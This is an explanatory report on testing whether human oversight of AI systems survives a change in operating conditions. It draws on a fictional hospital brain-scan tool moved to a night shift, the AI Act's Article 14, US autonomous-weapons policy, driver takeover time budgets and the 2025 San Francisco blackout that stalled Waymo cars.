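# Checking that human oversight of an AI system still works in new operating conditions

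## What human oversight is and how new conditions can undo it

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people assigned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce the harm it may cause. A radiologist does this work when she checks a program's reading of a scan before signing the report. So does an operator who watches a fleet of driverless cars and orders one to pull over. Laws and safety rules require oversight for certain systems, including those the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk.

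An organisation sets up the oversight for particular *operating conditions*, meaning the cases the system handles, the place, the staff, their workload, the time they have and the equipment connected to the system. The *approved conditions* are those for which the organisation tested and accepted the oversight. When the system is used in a different place, at a different hour or with different people, someone has to check whether the oversight still works.

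The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it is a mistake to assume automated systems will stay within predetermined conditions. One of its examples is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Human oversight is the usual remedy for such surprises, and the EDPS accepts it as one if the person has enough time to react and an interface that helps. But new conditions can also leave the person with too little time or an interface that no longer helps.

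### Who oversees, and what the work consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's behaviour and outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, the organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it; someone who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. The framework measures effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe harm becomes, so a person with a stop button provides effective oversight only if harm falls.

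Human oversight is a repeated loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In the framework's radiology example, a radiologist notices that the AI tool has marked something that isn't there, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Other people go through the same loop more slowly. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the conditions it handles badly.

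Human oversight has to achieve more in some cases than in others. The least demanding version is a handover, where people take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because a wrong output may look just like a right one. The hardest version is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

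An *overseer* is a person an organisation has assigned to do this work. One person can hold the roles of both overseer and user, as the radiologist does, but different people can also hold them. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, describes a driverless fleet whose passengers can do nothing except contact a remote overseer.

Two organisations share responsibility for human oversight. The *provider* builds and supplies the AI system, and the *deployer* uses it. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that under the AI Act the provider determines the oversight measures, building some into the product and leaving others to the deployer, who then picks people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out. Neither organisation is likely to have all the relevant knowledge.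 NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, points out that a developer who understands a model deeply is unlikely to know how others will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. The provider may therefore never have seen the conditions in which its product is used, such as a night shift.

The same talk distinguished two common arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

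### Verification, validation, audit and certification

The running example is an invented hospital whose radiology department buys a tool that flags possible bleeding in the brain on head CT scans. Experienced radiologists use the tool during the day. They look at every scan, flagged or not, and sign every report, so they are in the loop for the diagnosis. The tool also moves flagged scans to the front of the queue without asking anyone, so the radiologists are only on the loop for that function. If the tool wrongly leaves a scan at the back, the scan stays there until someone reaches it or intervenes.

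Before the hospital approves this arrangement it wants evidence that the oversight works. Four different activities could supply some, and people often confuse them.

*Verification* is a check that something meets a stated requirement. Suppose the hospital requires that a flag disappear from the report within five seconds of an override. A technician can check this without a radiologist by overriding 200 flags, timing how long each takes to disappear, and comparing the times with the requirement. Verification sometimes doesn't involve using the system at all, because the evidence can come from alternative calculations or a review of documents, according to the *verification* entry in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

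*Validation* is a check that something serves its purpose in real use. Here, the purpose is to ensure that a patient still gets treatment when the tool misses their bleed. To validate the oversight, the hospital has its own radiologists read the department's ordinary scans at the ordinary pace, establishes the true diagnoses later, and counts how many of the tool's errors the radiologists caught. According to NIST, validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and some insight into the user. Oversight can therefore pass verification but fail validation, for example if the override button works but nobody presses it when they should.

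An *audit* is an examination of evidence against requirements set beforehand. This definition is close to the wording of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work. For example, if the hospital requires a senior radiologist to review every override within a week, an auditor pulls three months of logs and counts the reviews that took place.

*Certification* is a formal statement by a responsible body that something meets the requirements. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, that body must be an independent third party, and a provider's statement about its own product is called a "declaration". A certification applies only within its stated scope. For example, if an outside body certified that the hospital's tool and its oversight meet a published standard for daytime use by radiologists, the certification would not cover any other use.

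The meanings of these words are not fully settled, especially that of "validation". In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, it means confirming that something is *plausible* for an intended use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* uses a different ISO definition, in which validation confirms that the requirements for the intended use "have been fulfilled". A hospital that reads "validated" in a provider's brochure should ask which meaning the provider intends. NIST was still seeking comments on how to define these terms for AI when it released a draft framework in August 2026, with comments due in October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

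### The same tool at night

The hospital in the invented example is pleased with its tool and, without any change by the provider, extends it to the emergency department, where one junior doctor covers the night shift.

| | Approved conditions | New conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Version 4.1 | Version 4.1 |
| Cases | Ward patients and planned scans | Falls, road accidents, patients who cannot lie still |
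| Overseer | Experienced radiologists, with colleagues next door | One junior doctor |
| Time and workload | Reading scans is the whole job | Reading scans between treating patients |
| Authority | Radiologist overrides; clinical lead on site can suspend the tool | Doctor may override after phoning a consultant at home; nobody on site can suspend the tool |

The setting is realistic enough. Outside regular hours, head scans often go to residents (doctors still training as radiologists) or junior radiologists, according to *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*.

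A change in the mix of cases can weaken human oversight even when an AI tool remains just as accurate on each kind of case. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* covers 682 injured patients at a point where a real tool of this kind was in use. Of those with major injuries, 38.4% had a bleed, compared with 9.6% of those with minor injuries. A hypothetical tool might flag 90% of the scans that show a bleed and wrongly flag 10% of the scans that don't, in both groups. Among 1,000 patients with major injuries, it would raise about 346 correct flags and 62 false ones, so 85% of its flags would be right. Among 1,000 patients with minor injuries, it would raise about 86 correct flags and 90 false ones, so only 49% would be right. With about half the flags wrong, the doctor may well start to dismiss them.

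The two rates may also change. Gaube and colleagues note that a head-scan tool may do worse when patients move, images are badly acquired, patients have had earlier brain surgery, or the scanner or patient population is different. Working at a different hour does not necessarily change the cases, though. Among the 682 patients, major injuries made up 16.4% of cases on the day shift and 16.5% on the night shift, so injuries in that hospital were about as serious at night as during the day. In the invented hospital, most of the change in cases comes from the move to another department.

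The next change is in the people who read the scans. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that diagnostic accuracy on head scans varies with the reader's experience, workload and fatigue. It is less clear how much experience matters when reading without AI, and the effect may be small. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* cites two earlier studies that compared residents with specialists on after-hours scans, in which residents made wrong calls about bleeding on 0.4% and 0.6% of all scans. Those figures don't measure whether a junior doctor will contradict a machine that has just marked a scan as clear.

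There is also evidence in favour of the move. In the study of 682 patients, the tool and junior radiologists together did better than either did alone. This is a good reason to want the tool on the night shift. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the whole gain could come from the tool catching what the juniors overlooked, with the juniors catching hardly anything that the tool overlooked. A combined score cannot separate the two. (Staff can also change without anyone leaving, if long reliance on the tool wears down their skill.)

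Oversight also depends on the overseer's time, workload and authority. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that delays are reported more often on night shifts, when many patients arrive and when staff are few. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* puts the average off-hours delay at about four hours. Reading a scan takes only about 8 minutes when it is normal and 13 to 14 when it shows a bleed, so most of the delay is queueing. At those speeds a doctor who did nothing else could read between four and seven scans an hour. The junior doctor in the example also has patients to treat, and so could read fewer.

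Authority is the easiest of these to overlook, since it often stays the same on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Client advisors had the formal power to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that power, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. These programmes show that workload and management can make a formal power to override ineffective, though neither is an example of good oversight failing after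 a system moved to new conditions.

### What a test of the software can detect

The obvious way to check the tool for its new job is to run it on a collection of scans with known diagnoses and score the output. If the hospital takes those scans from its own emergency department, the test can pick up the change in cases: the tool may miss more bleeds there, or raise more false alarms. (If it reuses the scans from the original approval, the test won't pick up even that.)

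Nothing else in the table above can affect the score, because no person takes part in the test. The hospital could replace the radiologists with the junior doctor, halve the time per scan and disconnect the override button without changing the score. NIST notes more generally that a system that appears to work well in one evaluation may not work well in deployment, where people interact with it differently.

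Procedures triggered only by a new software version have the same gap. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sensibly recommends that organisations re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. But the hospital is still on version 4.1, so this rule would not prompt anyone to examine the night shift. Other items in the checklist would, such as a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

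### Good performance and good oversight are separate questions

How well the AI performs in the new setting is a separate question from how well people can catch and correct its mistakes there, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose that by day the tool misses 10 of every 100 bleeds and the radiologists catch 9 of those 10, leaving one patient undiagnosed. If the tool misses only 5 of every 100 at night but the junior doctor catches just 1 of them, four patients go undiagnosed.

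The *detection rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that overseers catch, fell from 90% by day to 20% at night. The number of errors that get through is the number the system makes multiplied by one minus the detection rate, so it rose from 10 × 0.1 = 1 by day to 5 × 0.8 = 4 at night. These numbers are invented but plausible. Someone who looked only at the tool's own score would have reported the move as an improvement, because the tool made fewer errors at night.

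Good oversight doesn't make up for a bad system. The EDPS checklist treats a system's need for frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm as a design defect, and advises against using the system until someone has addressed the risks. So the hospital should still test the software, using scans from the emergency department. Even if the results are good, it would also have to find out whether the junior doctor, at three in the morning with a full waiting room, would notice a bleed that the tool had missed and could act in time.

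## Turning an oversight requirement into claims that can be tested

Before the hospital can test whether its night doctor can oversee the head-scan tool, it has to decide what counts as passing. The claim "the doctor oversees the tool effectively" is untestable because it sets no limit on how many of the tool's errors the doctor may miss or how long a correction may take. A testable claim needs a measure and a *threshold*, the result that separates a pass from a fail. The natural place to look for thresholds is the law that requires the oversight.

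### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems in five paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces them as they stood on 27 July 2026.

Under paragraph 1, the design of a high-risk system, including its interface, must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used for its intended purpose or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 3 divides the oversight measures between provider and deployer, as described earlier, and requires them to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Because context counts, the night shift may need different measures from the day shift.

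Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
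- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it ends up in a *safe state*, one that causes no harm.

An overseer may be able to do all this and still not do it. For example, a doctor who has had an hour's training on automation bias is aware of it but may still accept nearly all of the tool's outputs.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

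The requirement for two reviewers is the only quantity in Article 14, and an auditor can check it from a log. But the number of reviewers doesn't measure how many false matches they stop, which is what matters. Suppose each reviewer working alone would wrongly confirm 20 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, both will confirm 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. Gaube and colleagues noticed a related problem when they wrote down the oversight roles for an imagined hiring system with two designated overseers, which is that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

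### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US weapons policy is even vaguer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

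Parts of the directive are concrete enough that an engineer could write tests for them. The interface must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and it must give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input from the operator.

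The word "appropriate" is harder to test, and the US government left it vague on purpose. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for the risk and reliability of the weapon's autonomy, but a weapon could meet those thresholds and still leave its operator no time to think.

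A 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security describes a case that an update could settle. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The approval depended on an unstated condition, that the formation would hold together for 20 minutes. If someone had written that condition down, the operator would at least know when the approval had lapsed.

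Neither text sets a minimum detection rate. Most people would call the junior doctor's rate of 20% in the earlier example ineffective, but the word "effectively" doesn't specify whether the minimum is 30%, 60% or 90%. The omission is reasonable, because no single number could suit hiring, head scans and air defence, but it means that nearly anything might count as compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

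### Five things that have to go right

It helps to break "effective" into smaller parts. Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions, of which three concern monitoring and two concern intervention.

The first is *information availability*. Signs of trouble have to reach the overseer in time, which won't happen if the system hides them, delays them or scatters them over several screens. If the night doctor's screen showed only flagged scans, even an excellent doctor couldn't see a bleed that the system had failed to flag.

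*Information detection* means that the overseer notices the signs. A poor interface, too little viewing time, poor training or inattention can prevent this. *Information interpretation* means that the overseer works out what the signs mean. For example, a doctor may see a pale patch, remember that the tool marked the scan as clear, and conclude that the patient moved. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in, and how much is enough depends partly on how serious the overseer thinks a mistake would be. A junior doctor who is afraid of waking a consultant unnecessarily will want more evidence.

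*Oversight capability* is whether the person can act. It includes permission, skill and willingness, though Article 14 doesn't mention willingness. The Polish job centre advisors had permission to override, but some of their managers discouraged them from using it.

The last precondition is *intervention feasibility*, meaning that some available action would reduce the harm without unacceptable downsides. A stop button doesn't guarantee this. In the framework's air traffic example, controllers can't pause an aircraft in flight, so if they switched off a faulty prediction tool, they would still have to keep the same aircraft apart, but with less help.

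All five must hold for the same case, so a good result on one is little evidence that the oversight works as a whole. The framework does not give a threshold for any of them.

### How the draft European standard divides the subject

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support the AI Act. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's page on the draft, gives 7 August 2026 as its publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. DIN still lists it as a draft. (Older guidance may use a different number. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, places human oversight in part 1 of the standard, together with logging and transparency.)

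Under risk management, the draft's contents list has separate headings for the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, the review of oversight assignments, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The list doesn't show whether any clause sets a number. Time and workload both changed in the hospital's move to the night shift.

The list has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. On an ordinary reading, the hospital could use all three. A senior radiologist who rereads last week's scans is doing a retrospective review. A doctor who looks at a scan because the tool flagged it is responding to an alert, and one who reads every scan as it comes in is monitoring continuously. The choice matters a great deal here because a bleed the tool misses sets off no alert, so a doctor who relied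 on alerts would never catch it. The senior radiologist would catch it a week late, which may help later patients more than the patient who had the bleed.

Automation bias appears under two headings, awareness and testing, which separate what a doctor knows about the bias from what the doctor does when the tool is wrong.

The functions for intervening are disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. In the hospital, a doctor might disregard a "clear" result by reading the scan as if the tool had never run, or override it by replacing it with their own result. They might reverse an earlier action of the tool, such as its placement of a scan at the back of the queue. For the safe state, the hospital might switch off automatic sorting so that doctors read scans in the order they arrived, though whether that is safe depends on how long the queue is. For remote biometric identification,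 the list also includes mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent. The earlier arithmetic about two reviewers depended on that independence.

The finished standard probably won't give the hospital a pass mark for brain bleeds. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the page on the draft from BSI, the British standards body. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, doesn't provide a pass mark either, because it covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The hospital therefore has to write its own claims for now.

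### Five claims for the night shift

The table below shows a first draft the hospital might write, with one claim for each precondition. All the numbers are invented. The *false override rate* in the third row is the share of the tool's correct outputs that the doctor rejects.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Test | Conditions assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every head scan reaches the night doctor's screen, flagged or not | Minutes from the end of the scan | 5 or less for 99% of scans | Compare timestamps from four weeks of nights | Scanner and network working normally |
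| The doctor notices bleeds that the tool missed | Share of missed bleeds where the doctor marks the right area within an hour of the scan | At least 95% | Doctors read scans with known diagnoses during real shifts | One junior doctor, also treating patients; at most two head scans an hour |
| The doctor judges correctly what the scan shows | Share of the marked bleeds that the doctor calls bleeds; false override rate | At least 95%; at most 2% | Score the final judgments from the same readings | As above; about one patient in ten has a bleed |
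| The doctor can and does get permission to override | Share of cases in which the doctor phones the consultant and gets an answer within 5 minutes | At least 95% | Stage cases at night without warning the consultant | One consultant, on call for this hospital only |
| The override gets help to the patient | Minutes from the override to the treating team's response | 10 or less for 95% of overrides | Stage overrides at night | Treating team in the building and free |

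The third row needs two thresholds because a doctor could catch every missed bleed by rejecting every "clear" result. Even a modest false override rate produces many mistakes, because the tool is usually right. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with minor injuries, the tool missed about 10 bleeds and gave a correct result for about 900 patients. A doctor with a 5% false override rate would wrongly reject about 45 correct results while catching about 9 of the missed bleeds. With that many false alarms, the consultant might soon stop taking the doctor's calls seriously.

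The last column shows when the hospital's evidence stops applying. At 8 to 14 minutes a scan, two scans an hour take 16 to 28 minutes of the doctor's time. Four would take 32 to 56 minutes, leaving as little as 4 minutes for patients. If the department regularly gets four an hour, the results in the second and third rows come from a lighter workload than the doctor now has.

Thresholds that each look strict can be rather lax in combination. Suppose the tool misses 100 bleeds, every claim just passes, and each rate holds among the cases that got past the previous step. Then 99 of those scans reach the screen in time, the doctor notices about 94 of the bleeds and recognises 89, gets permission for 85, and gets help in time for 81. The night shift could therefore pass all five tests while 19 of every 100 missed bleeds went uncorrected. To correct 90 of them, the hospital would need a success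 rate of about 98% at every step. The times can also add up to as much as 75 minutes between the scan and the treating team's response, and a clinician has to judge whether that is soon enough.

### Where the thresholds should come from

It therefore makes more sense to start from the harm and work backwards. Say the hospital does 2,000 head scans a year at night, 200 of them show a bleed, and the tool misses 20 of those. If the hospital will tolerate at most 2 uncorrected misses a year, the doctor and everyone who helps must correct at least 18 of the 20, or 90%. In general, with *E* errors a year and a tolerated number *H*, the share that people have to correct is at least

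1 − *H*/*E*.

The draft table reaches only 81%, which would leave about 4 patients a year. The hospital could raise its thresholds or change the arrangement. Letting the junior doctor override without a phone call would remove a step and bring the figure to about 85%, but the consultant would no longer catch the doctor's own mistakes.

The formula also shows why a threshold from one setting may be wrong in another. If the number of scans doubles and everything else stays the same, the tool misses 40 bleeds and the required share rises to 95%. If the hospital sets its tolerance as a rate per patient instead of a number per year, the required share doesn't change with the number of scans. The hospital still has to recalculate it when the case mix changes, because more bleeds among the same number of patients means more misses.

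*H* is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable and in exchange for what, so it can't be calculated. A sensible starting point is to compare it with the number of bleeds that go undiagnosed by day, or the number that went undiagnosed at night before the tool arrived. The provider should supply its best evidence on how often the tool misses bleeds, but neither the provider nor a manager who needs the night shift approved should choose *H*, since both benefit from a lenient limit. The people responsible for patient safety, such as the clinical safety officer and senior radiologists, should choose it, preferably with patients present. They should write it down before anyone sees a test result, because that makes it much harder to defend a poor result afterwards as the best anyone could have done.

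There is also a case for having a medical society or regulator set a minimum threshold, which hospitals could make stricter but not looser. Otherwise, a patient's protection depends on which hospital the ambulance reaches, and an understaffed hospital has an incentive to choose a threshold that is easy to meet.

Whoever sets a shared minimum chooses for people who aren't present, so outsiders need to be able to see how that choice was made. This is already an issue in Europe. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the European Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of these standards more transparent.

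Head scans are a fairly easy case, because doctors usually find out later who had a bleed. Langer and colleagues point out that some risks have no such clear answer to check against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An employer who wants to know whether its overseers catch unfair rankings of job applicants has to choose a definition of "unfair" before it can count how many they catch, and someone who prefers another definition may reject the result.

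### Checklists and experiments

Once the hospital has written down its claims, it could use a yes-or-no checklist or watch what doctors do when the tool is wrong. Langer and colleagues make the case for each method in a position paper that reports no trial of either.

Their sample checklist items come almost directly from Article 14: someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. Auditors already work this way for other products. It is cheap, and an organisation knows in advance what to do, which matters most to a small business with no compliance department. But all three items could be true of a night shift on which the doctor catches one in five missed bleeds. The list also has no natural end, because one could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the longest time anyone should spend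 on oversight without a break.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect problematic outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance to see which kind of explanation from the tool helps overseers most. Experiments provide direct evidence of the effect of oversight, but running them takes substantial resources. The organisation needs people who can run and interpret such studies, one study often isn't enough, and a result from one context may not apply in another. It is also unclear whether to repeat the work after every software update or change of staff. The hospital's tool misses only about 20 bleeds a year at night, so the hospital also can't simply wait for enough misses to study.

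Langer and colleagues propose combining checklists and experiments. An organisation might, for example, begin with a checklist and add an experiment only if the checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. This saves money, but a clear answer can still be misleading. With a trained doctor and a working stop button, the night shift would get a clear yes on every sample item, and nobody would order an experiment. It would be safer for the organisation to decide based on how severe the possible harm is and whether conditions differ from those in the last column of the table.

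A "no" on a checklist is more trustworthy than a "yes". If the hospital asks whether anyone on site at night can suspend the tool, it finds that nobody can, and it can fix that before it pays for a study. It can test most of the first, fourth and fifth claims with timestamps and staged calls at moderate cost. It needs the experiment for the second and third claims, which are about what a tired doctor sees and concludes when the tool has marked a scan as clear.

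## Testing whether people can intervene in time

A doctor who spots a bleed that the AI missed still has to get help to the patient before the damage is permanent. An *end-to-end test* of this starts with the overseer's action and finishes with its effect in the world. Pressing the override button and checking that the software records it shows only that the software received a command.

The invented hospital's draft claims already include one such test, which times an override until the treating team responds. A test of the stop function might start when the clinical lead suspends the tool from home at 3 a.m. and end when the doctor is reading scans in order of arrival, including those the tool had already moved in the queue. Reversal is harder to test because the tool's output may have spread. If a "clear" result went into the patient's record and a nurse then sent the patient home, correcting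 the record isn't enough, because the patient has already left. The tester has to trace every copy of the result and everyone who acted on it. The hospital can use a fictitious patient for these tests, but it needs the real network, the real night shift and the staff who would have to respond.

A system may also receive a command and not carry it out. The robotaxi company Waymo employs remote assistance agents, who answer requests from its cars' software. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents only give advice, which the software can reject. This protects passengers from an agent's mistake, but it means a test has to count the rejections. Because the agents respond to requests rather than watch the cars continuously, they may never hear about an error the software hasn't recognised.

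### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. The whole intervention has to fit within it:

*alert* + *attention* + *decision* + *action* + *effect* < *time to harm*

The terms on the left are the times it takes for an alert to reach the overseer, for the overseer to turn to the problem, to decide what to do and to do it, and for the action to take effect.

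Take a car that drives itself on a motorway at 100 km/h while the driver does something else. A crash blocks the lane ahead, and the car beeps to tell the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people through this in a driving simulator, nine times each. The beeps came 7 seconds before the car would reach the crash, or about 194 metres away. The clock started at the beeps, so the alert term is zero. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to look up, 1 to decide, 0.5 to start steering and 2.5 to change lanes (all assumed), the sum is

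0 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 5.5 seconds,

which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare. A driver who needs 3.5 seconds to look up takes 7.5 seconds in total and hits the crash.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews several definitions of *takeover time* and adopts the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. This time is 3 seconds for the first driver above and 5 for the second. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which real takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled about 550 metres before responding. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, which would have been too short for that driver.

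Every driver in the simulator avoided the crash, but some only narrowly. Drivers did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after resuming control, and more time helped little. If they take 3 seconds to resume control, they would need a total of 8 or 9 seconds instead of 7. With the same 7 seconds in denser traffic, drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision, so a time budget that works on an empty road may be too short in traffic.

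The conditions were also favourable, because the drivers had practised and each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour may be slower. Giving everyone much more time isn't a complete solution. Liang and colleagues note that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and pay less attention to later ones.

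A tester should time the whole intervention in each trial and look at the slowest results. Adding up average times from separate tests of each step can hide slow interventions, since a tired person may be slow at every step. A fast intervention can also be unsafe, as when a driver takes the wheel after one second but swerves into another car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because the driver's understanding of the situation also matters.

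### When stopping is safe

A safe state can make the time budget much longer. If a robotaxi pulls over to the kerb, a human agent may have many minutes to work out what to do next. The agent has less time if the car stops in the middle of a junction, because the problem must be resolved before an ambulance needs to get through.

When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach a state engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for four years that the industry's standard definition of this state needs a minimum requirement. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the label for cars that need no human fallback. His argument is reasonable, because if any stop counts as safe, a car can pass a safe-state test while blocking a fire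 engine.

Companies describe their fallbacks in fairly general terms. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. To test such a claim, testers have to trigger the fallback in many places: beside a free kerb, on a street with no parking, in a junction, in a tunnel, and outside a fire station. In each place, they should record where the vehicle stops, whom it blocks and how long it can stay there.

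It is easy to forget that a car that stops safely with a nearly empty battery may soon be unable to move when someone asks it to. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

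Most of the timeline comes from two filings with California's utilities regulator. One is by Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
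| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
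| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of cars in the way than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The people who could see the blocked streets therefore had to wait to get through to Waymo.

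Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area during those hours, and each stopped about twice on average. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the city agrees that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

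Although an agent had only minutes to free a car, Waymo's managers had hours to decide whether to keep the fleet on the road. Continuing might have been reasonable at noon, when the cars were handling the conditions. By 3 p.m. Waymo's own buildings had lost power, but the company didn't suspend service until almost three hours later. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The suspension didn't clear the streets, as the reports from 6 to 8 p.m. show, so an end-to-end test of it would have to run until the last car was out of the way.

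Waymo said it had set up the confirmation protocol "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". The protocol had worked in smaller outages, which was evidence in its favor, but fewer cars had needed an answer at once during those outages.

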